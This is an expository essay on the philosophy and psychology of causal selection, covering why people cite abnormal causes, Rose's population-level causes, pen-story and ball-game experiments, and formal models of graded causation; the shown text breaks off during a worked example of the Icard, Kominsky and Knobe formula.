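To show a bias, researchers need cases where the right explanation is known. In *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted*, Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian (2025) therefore compared people's explanations with established science. They ran seven experiments with a total of 1,673 children and adults, and two with 275 scientists from leading departments. Even the scientists gave too much weight to inherent properties and too little to outside factors when explaining phenomena that were unfamiliar to them.

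Horne and colleagues also studied major changes of explanation in the history of Western science, and found that the first explanations tended to cite inherent properties, while later ones brought in outside factors more consistently. A familiar example is the change from Aristotle's theory that stones fall because of their own heavy nature to Newton's theory that stones and the Earth attract each other. This evidence is harder to interpret than the experiments. If early scientists had proposed inherent and outside causes equally often, but the inherent ones were more often wrong, the explanations that later scientists replaced would still be mostly inherent.

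The bias seems to come at least partly from limits on attention and memory. *Inherence bias in explanation increases with age and cognitive impairment* reports a study in which people explained surprising scientific discoveries, and the bias was stronger with age and cognitive impairment. Limits on attention and memory would explain this result. They would also mean that people can avoid the bias if they have the time and knowledge to look further. Renoux and colleagues stress that its strength varies with the person and the situation.

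Believing in the wrong cause can also change what people think is fair. Renoux and colleagues describe an experiment in which four- to eight-year-olds heard about two groups on a distant planet, one with higher status than the other. Most of the children's explanations cited inherent traits, such as the higher group being smarter or working harder, and children who gave these explanations were more likely to say that the difference was fair. So a newspaper that reports only that most pupils at a certain school failed an exam may mislead its readers as well as leave them unsatisfied. Some will conclude that the pupils are not very bright, when perhaps nobody had taught them half the syllabus.

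## What counts as abnormal, and compared with what

In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that singling out one condition as the cause of an event has no scientific basis. He imagined a man who eats a dish and dies. People say that the dish killed him, though he might have survived it with a different constitution or in better health. Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, because each was needed, and he called the way people choose one of them "capricious".

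Mill's main evidence is a stone that sinks in water. It sinks only if the Earth exists, the stone is within reach of the Earth's gravity, and the stone is denser than water. Mill points out that people can correctly call any of these conditions the cause. But the example doesn't show that they choose at random. "Because it is denser than water" explains why the stone sank when a piece of wood would have floated, while "because of the Earth's gravity" explains why it went down rather than sideways. Someone wondering about the wood would not accept the answer about gravity.

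Mill also noticed that people often pick the condition that came last, so when a man slips on a ladder and dies, they mention the slip and not his weight. But they may also pick something that did not happen, as in "The army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post." Mill has no rule that explains why people mention the sentinel and not the army's cook, who was not keeping watch either.

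### Hart and Honoré's answer

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a rule in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Lawyers cannot stop at Mill's whole set of conditions. Once a court finds that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, it must decide whether a later event, such as someone else's act, frees the defendant from liability. Judges often say they settle this by common sense, but the legal scholar Jane Stapleton has called that "an empty slogan". *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers 2018) defends Hart and Honoré's view that common sense follows principles we can state.

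One principle is that people cite an *abnormal* condition, one that is not part of the usual state or working of the thing in question. A short circuit can explain why a house burned down, but the oxygen in the air cannot. But oxygen could explain a fire in a laboratory where the staff take care to keep it out. Hart and Honoré add that custom and convention often determine what is normal. A sentinel has a duty to be at his post and a cook does not, so only the sentinel's absence is abnormal.

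The other principle is that people cite deliberate human acts as causes, whether or not they are unusual. Suppose someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken. As the flames are dying out, a second person pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say the second person caused the forest fire, although it would not have happened without the cigarette.

Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, considers this an advance on earlier theories, such as the theory that people cite whatever they can control. But he points out that many ordinary causes also explain things, as when the sun warms a rock, when Smith, who is old, dies of pneumonia, as many old people do, or when Jones changes jobs to earn more money. Lipton thinks that when we leave out such causes, it is because we assume the listener already knows about them, not because we deny that they are causes.

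An abnormal condition can also fail to explain. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. If he had not sped, he would have reached the junction at a different moment and missed the lorry. Yet we would not say the speeding caused the collision. Lipton's reason is that the speeding did not make a collision any more likely.

### Mackie's causal field and the abnormal conditions model

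In 1965 the philosopher John Mackie made Mill's idea of a set of conditions more exact. When a short circuit burns a house down, it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the fire. The short circuit is insufficient by itself, because there also has to be something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. The set is unnecessary, because the fire could have started without a short circuit, for example from an overturned oil stove. Mackie called such a part an *INUS condition*, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

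Oxygen is an INUS condition too. Mackie used the idea of a *causal field* to explain why we leave it out. The field is the range of cases within which we are looking for a difference. For example, a man may develop skin cancer after exposure to radiation. If the field is his own life, we are asking why he has cancer now and did not have it before, and the radiation may be the answer. If the field is all the men who were exposed to that radiation, the radiation cannot be the answer because it does not distinguish him from the rest, but some difference in his constitution might be.

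Mackie thought it was generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as part of the field or as a possible cause. So his account allows for the caprice Mill described, but only in the choice of field. Once we have chosen a field, what makes a difference within it is a matter of fact.

In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986), Hilton and Slugoski brought these ideas into psychology as an alternative to the covariation theory. On their *abnormal conditions focus model*, people ask whether the event would have happened without a given condition, and whether that condition distinguishes the event from the normal case.

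The model accounts for the preference for faulty seals over oxygen in the Challenger case. As Miller notes, there was oxygen in the atmosphere at every launch, including the ones that went well, so oxygen fails the second test. Faulty seals pass both, even though they were the less certain cause. (Miller credits Hilton and Slugoski with the example, but it must come from later work. Their paper appeared in January 1986, and the shuttle exploded on the 28th of that month.)

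The official inquiry into the Challenger accident blamed the design of the joint that the seals were meant to close, but the 24 earlier shuttle missions had flown with joints of the same basic design. This launch differed in the weather, which was far colder than at any earlier launch. The cold was therefore abnormal compared with the earlier launches, while the design was abnormal only by the standard that a joint like this ought to stay sealed.

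### Five kinds of abnormality

People who write about explanation often use "abnormal" for several different things. A condition may be rare in the population, unusual for the person or thing concerned, against a rule, a malfunction, or surprising to the listener. Each of the following cases is abnormal in only one of these ways:

- **Rare in the population.** Carla swims in the sea every morning, even in January. Few people do this, but it is routine for her, and the neighbour who sees her wet hair knows about it.
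- **Unusual for this person.** Tom always cycles to work, but today he takes the bus, as most of his colleagues do. He told them yesterday that he would.
- **Against a rule.** A woman drives at 35 miles an hour where the limit is 30. She does so every day, and so does nearly everyone else on that road.
- **A malfunction.** The office printer jams every afternoon, as printers of that model generally do, and the staff plan around it.
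- **Surprising to the listener.** A tourist in Berlin finds a supermarket closed on a Sunday. It closes every Sunday, like almost all German supermarkets, because the law requires it.

For any two of these standards, something can be abnormal by one and normal by the other, so it matters which we mean. "Carla swims every morning" is a good answer if a new neighbour asks why her hair is wet when everyone else's is dry. But it is a poor answer if her husband asks why she has caught a cold today, since she swam yesterday too.

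Surprise differs from the other four because it depends on what the listener knows. In *Attribution in Conversational Context*, speakers explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the listener knew about it. But oxygen can be a bad explanation of a fire even for a listener who doesn't know that fires need it, so its familiarity is not the only reason we leave it out. "Because there was oxygen in the air" would teach a child something if she didn't know this, but it would still be a bad answer if she wanted to know why this house burned down and the one next door did not.

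### How an event brings its alternatives to mind

In 1986, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed *norm theory*, which holds that people often judge whether an event is abnormal by comparing it with alternatives it brings to mind, rather than with expectations they already had. People remember similar occasions, or imagine the event with some detail changed, and it seems abnormal if it differs from most of what they come up with. For example, someone who opens the door to a postman wearing one shoe had probably formed no expectation about his shoes, but seeing one shoe makes her think of two.

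Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, quotes the principle that people more readily "undo" an event in imagination by changing something exceptional in the chain of causes than by changing something routine. For example, it is easy to imagine a postman who is wearing one shoe with both shoes on, but few people who see an ordinary postman would imagine him with only one.

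Kahneman had already studied this with Amos Tversky, using the story of Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version, Jones had taken an unusual route home, along the beach, to enjoy the view. In another, he took his normal route but left earlier than usual. Participants imagined that they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They changed the route more often in the first version, and the time he left more often in the second. The beach route was unusual compared with Jones's own habits, even if plenty of other people drive home that way.

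Miller notes that participants did not simply change the least probable event, which was presumably the two vehicles reaching the junction in the same second. Arriving at any other given second would have been just as improbable, so there is no usual moment to put in its place. When participants instead imagined being the teenager's relatives, they more often changed something he had done. The events and their probabilities were the same, so the alternatives that come to mind also depend on whom we are thinking about.

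### Unusual events and unusual causes

The abnormal thing may be the *explanandum*, which is why someone asks about it, or the *explanans*, which is why someone chooses it as the answer. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was interested in the explanandum. He described how we notice a surprising fact, think of a hypothesis that would make it "a matter of course", and so have a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The computer scientist David Leake describes programs that work in a similar way, by looking for explanations of anomalous events in news stories, such as the loss of Challenger.

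Peirce's hypothesis doesn't have to mention anything unusual. Two neighbours from a small town may be amazed to meet on a street in Tokyo, although both are there on ordinary holidays. An unusual event can also explain an ordinary fact. The lights in a hospital are on tonight, as they always are, but only because of an emergency generator. Nobody would ask why the lights were on unless they knew there was a power cut.

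Still, unusual events often have unusual causes, because if everything relevant had been as usual, the result would probably have been as usual too. So someone who wants to explain why a shuttle exploded is right to ask what was different about that launch. This reasoning is weaker where chance plays a large part. Railton's wheel of fortune can land on its one black stop without anything unusual happening first, and the small counties with very high rates of kidney cancer need not have anything unusual in their water.

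### Does "abnormal" just mean "absent from the foil"?

In a chapter of *Contemporary science and natural explanation* (edited by Hilton, 1988), the philosopher Germund Hesslow argued that we select causes by making comparisons. On his account, we always explain a *difference* between an object that has some property and a class of comparison objects that lack it. To explain why a spider has eight legs when beetles have six, we cannot cite anything that spiders and beetles share, even if it is necessary for having legs.

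Lipton's version is the *difference condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Suppose Ali broke his leg by falling on ice, and his brother did not break his. Ali's fall explains the difference only if his brother did not have a similar fall. It is not enough that his brother did not have Ali's particular fall, because that is trivially true.

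This condition fits an example from Hart and Honoré. A man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife blames the parsnips, while his doctor blames the ulcer. Hart and Honoré say this is because each regards a different factor as normal. But we could also say that the wife wants to know why he is ill tonight when he was well last night, and the doctor wants to know why he is ill when other people can eat parsnips safely.

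Lipton argues, against Hart and Honoré, that the parsnips would explain the indigestion even if the man ate them at every meal. This seems true for only some comparisons. If he had also eaten parsnips last night, they could not explain why he is ill tonight but was well last night. They might still explain why he is ill more often than his sister, who never eats them.

A condition can be absent from the foil without being abnormal, which is one problem with treating abnormality as nothing more than contrast. Hilton (1991) asks why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951. One possible answer is that in 1945 it did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. The absence of this threat was normal in 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons, and it explains the difference only because the threat existed by 1951.

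The foil also often leaves open which condition was absent. Cooper is happy with his coffee, and the foil is that he is unhappy, but he would be unhappy if the coffee lacked cream, sugar, or both. People who cite the cream seem to be comparing this morning with a *usual* morning, when there is sugar but no cream. Similarly, the army would have been ready for the enemy if either the sentinel or the cook had kept watch. We imagine the sentinel keeping watch because it was his job.

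What counts as abnormal depends on the foil. When we compare an event with another actual event, such as last night's dinner or an earlier launch, we can look at the facts to see what was different. When the foil is only that the event did not happen, we have to use our idea of what is normal to imagine what would have happened instead. Defining "abnormal" as "absent from the foil" is then circular, because we need to know what is normal before we can describe the foil. Schweder (1999), in *Causal explanation and explanatory selection*, similarly holds that people select causes using what they presuppose about a reference class.

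Contrast also fails to explain why people prefer normal causes in disjunctive cases. Diane is unhappy with her coffee only when it has neither sugar nor cream. When she gets both, the foil lacks both, so the difference condition doesn't explain why people tend to prefer the sugar.

Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, tries to explain causal selection without norms. She proposes that we select the causes that give the best trade-off between abstraction and stability. If she is right, our choice of causes follows a principle, which Mill denied, but it may not be the one Hart and Honoré proposed.

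### Causes that everyone shares

The *comparison class* is the group of cases we use to judge whether something is normal, and a different class can lead us to choose a different cause as the explanation. Suppose a woman gets stomach cramps after drinking milk because her body makes too little lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. She would have been fine if she had skipped the milk or if her body had made more lactase. In Denmark, where most adults drink milk and can digest it, people would blame her lack of lactase. In a country where few adults drink milk or can digest it, people would blame the milk.

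A condition shared by every member of the comparison class cannot explain why one member differs from the others, so people asking about that difference will not select it. They may even stop thinking of it as a cause. Woodward cites a 1991 study by Cheng and Novick in which participants did not judge a factor to be a cause at all if it was always present, as oxygen nearly always is.

This can lead scientists astray as well. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that medical researchers usually look for causes by comparing sick people with healthy people from the same population. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, these studies would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Here are some invented figures for a population of 10,000, a fifth of whom carry a gene that makes smoking more dangerous:

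| | Lung cancer if everyone smokes | Lung cancer if nobody smokes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people with the gene | 600 (30%) | 20 (1%) |
| 8,000 people without it | 800 (10%) | 80 (1%) |
| Whole population | 1,400 (14%) | 100 (1%) |

Suppose everyone smokes. Researchers who compare patients with healthy people will find that 43% of the patients carry the gene, compared with 16% of the healthy people, but they will find no difference in smoking. Yet there would still be 1,000 cases if the gene did no harm, and only 100 if nobody smoked.

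In Rose's terms, the causes of *cases* can differ from the causes of *incidence*, the rate at which a disease occurs in a population. The phrase "causes of cases" is slightly misleading. Assuming that smoking never prevents lung cancer, 1,300 of the 1,400 patients would not have had the disease if nobody smoked. So by the interventionist test, smoking caused most of the individual cases as well as the high rate. But smoking does not explain why these people got lung cancer and their neighbours did not. Rose granted that, in this sense, lung cancer would be genetic in such a population.

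One of his real examples concerned soft water and heart disease. Within Scotland, where all the water is soft, researchers saw no relation between how soft the local water was and how many people died of heart disease. They found a strong correlation when they looked at the whole of Britain, where water varies much more. Nobody could have discovered this correlation by studying Scotland alone, though it does not prove that soft water harms the heart.

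Rose also compared blood pressure among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. It varied about as much in both groups, and he thought genes probably accounted for most of the variation within each. But the whole range was higher in London. A complete explanation of why some Londoners have higher blood pressure than others could therefore miss why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

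A cause can strongly affect the rate of a disease and still be a poor predictor of who will get it, even when not everyone is exposed to it. Marmot reports in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that, in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and level of employment together accounted for only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer. Yet 95% of those who died of it were smokers. The two figures are compatible because most smokers do not die of lung cancer.

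Rose's distinction also shows how the generalisation claim and the abnormality claim fit together, though they can seem to conflict. To explain why most of a class scored around 50% on an exam, we need a cause that many of the students share, such as the topic the lecturer skipped. But if people prefer abnormal causes, we might expect them to ignore something that happened to the whole class.

They would be right to ignore it if they wanted to know why one student scored 80%. She missed the skipped topic too, so it cannot explain her score, but the textbook that only she had read might. If we ask why this class did worse than last year's, however, we are comparing classes, and it is abnormal for a lecturer to skip half the syllabus. So a cause can be normal within a group but abnormal compared with other groups.

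A shared cause can also explain an individual result when the foil is not another member of the group. If a student asks why she got 50% when she usually gets 75%, the skipped topic may be the explanation she needs. Her classmates missed it too, but she is comparing this exam with her own earlier ones.

Sometimes there is no other group to compare with. If every lecturer had always skipped the topic, students everywhere would have scored about 50%, and nobody would have thought the marks low. Skipping it would still have been a cause of those marks, since teaching it would have raised them. But someone would have had to teach it, or imagine teaching it, to find this out. Rose thought a cause is hardest to identify when it is present everywhere.

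The choice of comparison also affects what people do about a problem. Marmot considers villages where the water is unsafe. If we ask why only some children in such a village fall ill, we may learn that the healthy children's families boil their water, and we can advise the other families to do the same. If we ask why the village has more sick children than a neighbouring village, we may conclude that it needs a clean water supply.

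## Experiments on the preference for abnormal causes

Psychologists test the abnormality claim by telling people about an event with several causes, varying how normal one of the causes is, and seeing whether people's answers change. Kahneman and Tversky (1981) did something similar in *The Simulation Heuristic*, using a story about Mr Jones and a teenager who drove into his car.

Their participants were students at the University of British Columbia, who read about either Jones's unusual route or his unusually early departure. These are the first changes each group made when completing the "If only" sentence:

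| What the student changed | Unusual route (62 students) | Unusual time (61 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left work | 2 | 16 |
| His braking at an amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager being there | 13 | 18 |

More than half of the first group put Jones back on his usual route. In the second group, only about a quarter had him leave at his usual time, though that was still twice as many as changed his route. Many students in both groups had Jones drive on through the amber light instead of braking, even though he often braked like this in the story, so abnormality was not the only influence on their answers.

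Kahneman and Tversky compare these changes to cross-country skiing. Replacing something unusual with something usual is like going downhill, and adding something unusual is like climbing. People mostly make downhill changes. No student made the horizontal change of having Jones arrive two seconds earlier, which would replace one arbitrary moment with another.

These "If only" answers show which alternatives came to mind, not which cause people would have selected. To learn that, researchers have to ask about causes directly. As Kahneman and Tversky point out, it is natural to see the teenager's driving as the cause of the accident, yet only 13 of the 62 students in the first group removed him from the scene. In a further version of the story, 68% of students removed him when they completed the sentence for his own relatives, compared with 28% for Jones's.

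### The professor and the pens

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser studied this preference in 2008 with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. She has repeatedly reminded everyone that only administrative assistants may take them, but professors usually take them too. One morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did.

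Julia Driver suggested that people might single out rule-breakers only because breaking a rule is unusual. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) explain in *Two types of typicality* that the pen story tests this, because professors and assistants in the story both routinely take pens. Smith's behaviour is therefore typical of professors, so people cannot be singling him out because it is rare, and breaking a rule seems to matter in itself.

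People are more likely to call something the cause if it broke a rule. In a typical story from these experiments, Suzy is riding a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Billy climbs on without permission, and the horse breaks under their weight. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break, but they often disagree about such stories. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 144 stories about causes from 20 papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. For 46 of the stories, the answers split almost evenly.

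### Whether rarity matters too

In 2009, Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby changed the pen story so that assistants rarely took pens, although they were still allowed to. The assistant's act was now the unusual one, so Roxborough and Cumby expected people to see it as more of a cause than Knobe and Fraser's participants had. People did not, but their ratings of the professor differed from those in the earlier study, and Roxborough and Cumby took this as evidence that rarity affects causal judgements.

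Sytsma and colleagues were not persuaded by this comparison because Roxborough and Cumby had made it only after their own prediction failed, the students came from two countries, and one study had only 18 participants.

Sytsma and colleagues also noticed that researchers had been treating two kinds of rarity as one. An act can be rare in a population, like Carla's winter swimming, or unusual for the person who does it, as when Tom takes the bus instead of cycling. They separated the two in six experiments with a total of 1,675 participants, using versions of the pen story.

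How common pen-taking was among professors or among assistants made no significant difference, whether or not the story mentioned a rule. A person's own habits did make a difference, but contrary to the abnormality claim, people were *more* likely to say that someone caused the problem if he usually took pens. In one experiment, this effect outweighed that of the rule. When Professor Smith rarely took pens and the assistant, John, usually did, people rated John as more of a cause, although John had permission and Smith did not.

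Sytsma and colleagues had predicted both results. They think that when people say who caused a problem, they usually mean who is responsible for it. "Everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse, so what other professors do should not matter. But someone who always jaywalks seems more to blame for an accident than someone who rarely does, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely.

The effect of habits could have a simpler explanation. Someone who takes a pen almost every time he passes the desk may have taken several that day, and so done more to use up the supply. To rule this out, Sytsma and colleagues rewrote the story to remove the delay between the two people taking pens and the pens running out. Habits still had the same effect.

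These results are consistent, and most of the samples were large. But all six experiments used versions of one story, in which people cause a minor nuisance, so the results cannot show that rarity never matters.

### When both causes are needed, and when either is enough

Rarity did matter in a 2017 study by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, which Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) describe in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*. Participants read about another Professor Smith, who wants new computers and needs approval from both the IT committee and the budget committee. Some read that the budget committee almost always approves applications, and others that it almost never does. In both versions, both committees approve and she gets her computers. Participants agreed much more that the budget committee's approval caused this when they had read that it almost never approves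 applications.

The committee's own habits affected the ratings, as John's did in the pen story, but this time the *unusual* act received higher causal ratings. One possible reason is that nobody can be blamed for a committee's generosity in approving every application, whereas John can be blamed for being a nuisance if he takes pens every day.

Smith needs both approvals, so this story has a conjunctive structure, like Cooper's coffee. When either approval was enough, as either sugar or cream is for Diane, people rated the committee that rarely approves as *less* of a cause. Psychologists call the preference for the rarer cause *abnormal inflation* and its reversal *abnormal deflation*.

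In the conjunctive case, making one cause rarer also lowers the rating of the other. If the budget committee almost never approves, people see the IT committee's approval as less of a cause, even though the IT committee has done the same thing. Kominsky and colleagues studied this effect, called *supersession*, in 2015. It may also widen the gap between the professor's and the assistant's ratings in the pen story, if the professor's offence makes the assistant's act look less important.

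Most of these studies compared causes that are almost always present with causes that almost never are. Morris and colleagues also tested causes of intermediate probability. In their casino game, Joe closes his eyes and draws a ball from each of two boxes. He wins a dollar only if the left box gives him a green ball and the right box a blue one, and both do. Participants saw what share of the balls in each box had the winning colour, which ranged from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win.

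In this version, 999 people gave 4,964 ratings. Another 1,013 people gave 5,039 ratings of a version in which either ball was enough to win. The table shows how much the rating of the green ball changed, on average, for each extra 10 percentage points, as a percentage of the whole scale:

| | Joe needed both balls | Either ball was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Green became more common | down 2% | up 1% |
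| Blue became more common | up 3% | down 0.5% |

When Joe needed both balls, people saw the green ball as more of a cause if it was rare, and less of a cause if the *blue* ball was rare. So both abnormal inflation and supersession appeared in a game where nobody broke a rule. When either ball was enough, people saw the green ball as less of a cause if it was rare, as in the committee study, but this effect was only about half as strong. They also rated the green ball slightly lower if the blue ball was common, though earlier studies had found no such effect in disjunctive cases.

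The effect of rarity was also uneven. When Joe needed both balls, raising the share of green balls from 30% to 80% lowered the rating by only about a quarter of a point on the nine-point scale. When *every* ball in the left box was green, the rating fell much further, to 27% of the way up the scale, although the trend from the other boxes predicted at least 41%. Oxygen, the usual example of a normal cause, is more like the box with only green balls because it is always present. This example therefore probably makes the preference for rare causes look stronger than it is in most cases.

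When every ball in the right box was blue, it made no difference whether 10% or 90% of the balls in the left box were green. If the same is true of coffee, people should cite the cream in Cooper's cup about as readily whether his office has cream four days in five or once a fortnight, because it always has sugar.

### Two balls out of three

Some effects need several of their causes but not all. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, studied a game in which John draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two of the balls are coloured. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 5% from one urn, 50% from another and 95% from the third. John draws three coloured balls and wins. The 356 participants included in the analysis first played ten rounds themselves. For each urn, they then rated how much they agreed that John won "because he drew a colored ball" from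 it.

People gave the highest ratings to the ball from the 50% urn, and their ratings of the balls from the 5% and 95% urns did not differ significantly. If they simply preferred the rarest cause, they would have chosen the ball from the 5% urn. The 50% urn's lead over the 95% urn was small enough that it might seem due to chance, but Quillien and Lucas had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment.

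People may answer this way because they choose the draw on which winning usually depends, which in this game isn't the rarest one. A draw decides the game when exactly one of the other two balls is coloured. For the 50% urn, this happens in about 90% of games, because players usually get a coloured ball from the 95% urn and rarely get one from the 5% urn. For each of the other urns, it happens in only half of games.

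Konuk and colleagues also asked about pairs of draws. People agreed most that John won because he drew coloured balls from the 50% and 95% urns, although they had not rated the 95% urn above the 5% urn when judging each alone. So they were not just adding up or averaging their ratings of single draws. They may have been thinking of how players usually win, since 95% of winning games include coloured balls from both of these urns.

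This experiment bears more directly on explanation than most of the others, because participants judged statements about why John won. Morris and colleagues instead asked what *caused* Joe to win, and people may treat the two questions differently.

### Causes and responsibility

People cannot be assigning blame when they rate these draws, since Joe drew his balls blindly and nothing bad happened. Abnormal inflation, abnormal deflation and supersession all occur without anyone to blame. For the reversal between conjunctive and disjunctive cases, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* also cites Gerstenberg and Icard's 2020 study of judgements about physical events. The effect of broken rules is harder to separate from blame, because people who break a rule are often to blame for what follows.

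Miller describes how Samland and Waldmann compared bad outcomes with good ones. In a version of the pen story, people rated the professor's act as more than three times as strong a cause as the assistant's. In another story, an intern and a doctor both sign off on a drug for a patient, although interns aren't allowed to do this. The patient gets a double dose and recovers because of it. The intern broke a rule, as the professor did, but people rated the intern's act as only a slightly stronger cause than the doctor's.

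If people cared only about whether an act was abnormal, the happy ending should have made no difference. Hilton concludes that in such stories people take "cause" to mean "morally or institutionally responsible". However, the two stories differ in more than their endings. Breaking the rule about pens left the receptionist without any, which the rule is presumably there to prevent. The rule about interns is presumably there to protect patients from harm, but this patient wasn't harmed. A better test would change only the ending of one story.

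Mark Alicke had already found in 1992 that causal judgements depend on whether a person's motives are socially desirable. *The good, the bad, and the timely* reports judgements about effects that a person neither intended nor foresaw. People were less willing to say that the person had caused such an effect if it was bad than if it was neutral or good. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people first wanted to blame someone and then exaggerated that person's part in what happened.

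The paper suggests that this is because we don't hold people responsible for bad luck. We may let someone take credit for a happy accident, but we excuse them for an unhappy one, so we hesitate to say that they caused it. This fits better with the idea that "cause" can mean "responsible" than with the idea that people are always looking for someone to blame.

In a follow-up study by Samland and colleagues, how responsible adults thought someone was also depended on whether that person knew the rule they were breaking. Children did not make this distinction, but in both groups, judgements about causes went together with judgements about blame.

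The results may also depend on the language of the experiments. All the participants in the six pen experiments were native English speakers, and Konuk and colleagues recruited theirs from English-speaking countries. In English, "He caused the problem" can sound like an accusation. Experiments in a language with a more neutral word for causing might give different results for the pen story, though presumably not for the ball games.

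The responsibility reading explains the pen experiments well, including the surprising result about habits. It does not explain the ball games, where people still preferred the rarer draw when Joe needed both. The simplest conclusion is that rarity can influence causal judgements by itself, but people give it little weight when deciding who is responsible for a problem.

### Goals and preconditions

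Hart and Honoré thought that people cite deliberate human acts as causes whether or not the acts are unusual, as with the person who pours petrol on a dying fire. Experiments on everyday actions also suggest that people favour intentions as explanations even when the intentions aren't unusual. Suppose Fred buys a coffee. He needed both a goal, which was to have a coffee, and a precondition, which was having enough money. Miller reports that McClure and Hilton found that people prefer to explain ordinary actions like this by the goal. Abnormality can't explain this preference, because wanting a coffee is usually no more unusual than being able to pay for it.

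Participants also tended to think that the goal and the precondition together were more probable than the goal alone, the same mistake about probability that people made when they explained Kim's traffic accident. But here they still preferred the goal alone as the explanation, even though they considered it less probable.

Abnormality again has some influence when the precondition for an action is unlikely. If Fred buys a yacht, "because he likes sailing" doesn't explain how he could afford it. McClure and Hilton found that people no longer favoured the goal alone in such cases. They think this is because unlikely conditions are hard to control. Fred can choose to have a coffee almost any day, but he can buy a yacht only if he comes into enough money.

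People also give more weight to preconditions when they explain why an action failed. If Fred wanted a coffee but didn't have enough money, his desire for coffee cannot explain why he went without, and people give more weight to his lack of money.

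## Models of why abnormal causes are selected

A theory of causal selection has to explain why people prefer abnormal causes when an effect needs all of its causes, but normal ones when any one of them would have been enough. Four formal models offer explanations based on comparing what happened with what could have happened instead. They differ in which alternatives matter and what people do with them.

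Cooper, who needs both cream and sugar to enjoy his coffee, and Diane, who needs only one of them, can serve as the test. Suppose that their office kitchen has cream on one morning in ten and sugar on nine mornings in ten, and that the two are independent. This is what we should expect over 1,000 mornings:

| In the kitchen | Mornings | Cooper | Diane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream and sugar | 90 | happy | happy |
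| Cream only | 10 | unhappy | happy |
| Sugar only | 810 | unhappy | happy |
| Neither | 90 | unhappy | unhappy |

This morning the kitchen has both, and both colleagues are happy.

### Grading causes by their most normal witness

Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2018) begins with *structural equations*, which state what each event depends on. If 1 means present or happy and 0 means absent or unhappy, Cooper's happiness equals the smaller of the values for cream and sugar, and Diane's equals the larger.

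On their definition, an event caused an effect if the effect would not have happened without it, perhaps after we also change some other facts. An imagined world that shows this is called a *witness*. For Cooper, the witness for the cream is a world with sugar but no cream, and the witness for the sugar is a world with cream but no sugar. Diane would still be happy if we took away only the cream, so her witness for the cream must lack sugar too. Further conditions limit which facts we may change. If one assassin poisons a drink while a second stands by in case the first fails, these conditions make only the first a cause of the death.

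Halpern and Hitchcock then add a ranking of worlds from more to less normal. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened, and the better cause is the one with the more normal witness. Suppose we rank worlds by how often they occur. Mornings with only sugar are more common than mornings like today's, so the cream counts as a cause of Cooper's happiness. Mornings with only cream are rarer than today's, so the sugar does not count. For the same reason, oxygen does not count as a cause of an ordinary fire.

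The ranking can reflect rules instead of frequencies, so that the professor who takes a pen ranks as more of a cause than the assistant. It can also leave some worlds unranked against each other. Halpern and Hitchcock use this for a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, although nobody has poisoned it. The man survives, but most people would not say that the antidote saved him. The witness is a world with poison and no antidote. Poison and antidotes are both unusual, so neither the witness nor the actual world is clearly more normal, and the antidote does not count as a cause.

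The same reasoning oddly implies that neither cream nor sugar is a cause of Diane's happiness. Her witness is a world with neither ingredient. Having no sugar is unusual, but so is having cream, so we cannot rank this world against the actual one. Ranking by frequency avoids this problem, since both kinds of morning occur 90 times in 1,000. But cream and sugar still share a witness, so they rank equally as causes, whereas people tend to favour the sugar as the cause.

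The model therefore explains the preference for abnormal causes but not its reversal. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that the model also conflicts with people's judgements about several variations on a simple scenario. The paper suggests repairing the model with the idea that people who say "cause" often mean "responsible".

### Weighing necessity against sufficiency

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, combine two questions about a cause C. Would the effect have failed to happen without it? And would C have produced the effect even if other things had been different? Their formula is:

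strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity of C + P(C present) × sufficiency of C.

To find the necessity, we remove C and keep the other cause as it actually was. Cooper would have been unhappy without the cream, so its necessity for him is 1. For Diane it is 0, because she also had sugar. To find the sufficiency, we put C in place and let the other cause vary as it usually does. Cream makes Diane happy on any morning, so its sufficiency for her is 1. It makes Cooper happy only if there is also sugar, so its sufficiency for him is 0.9. The strengths are then:

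- Cream, for Cooper: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- Sugar, for Cooper: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19
- Cream, for Diane: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
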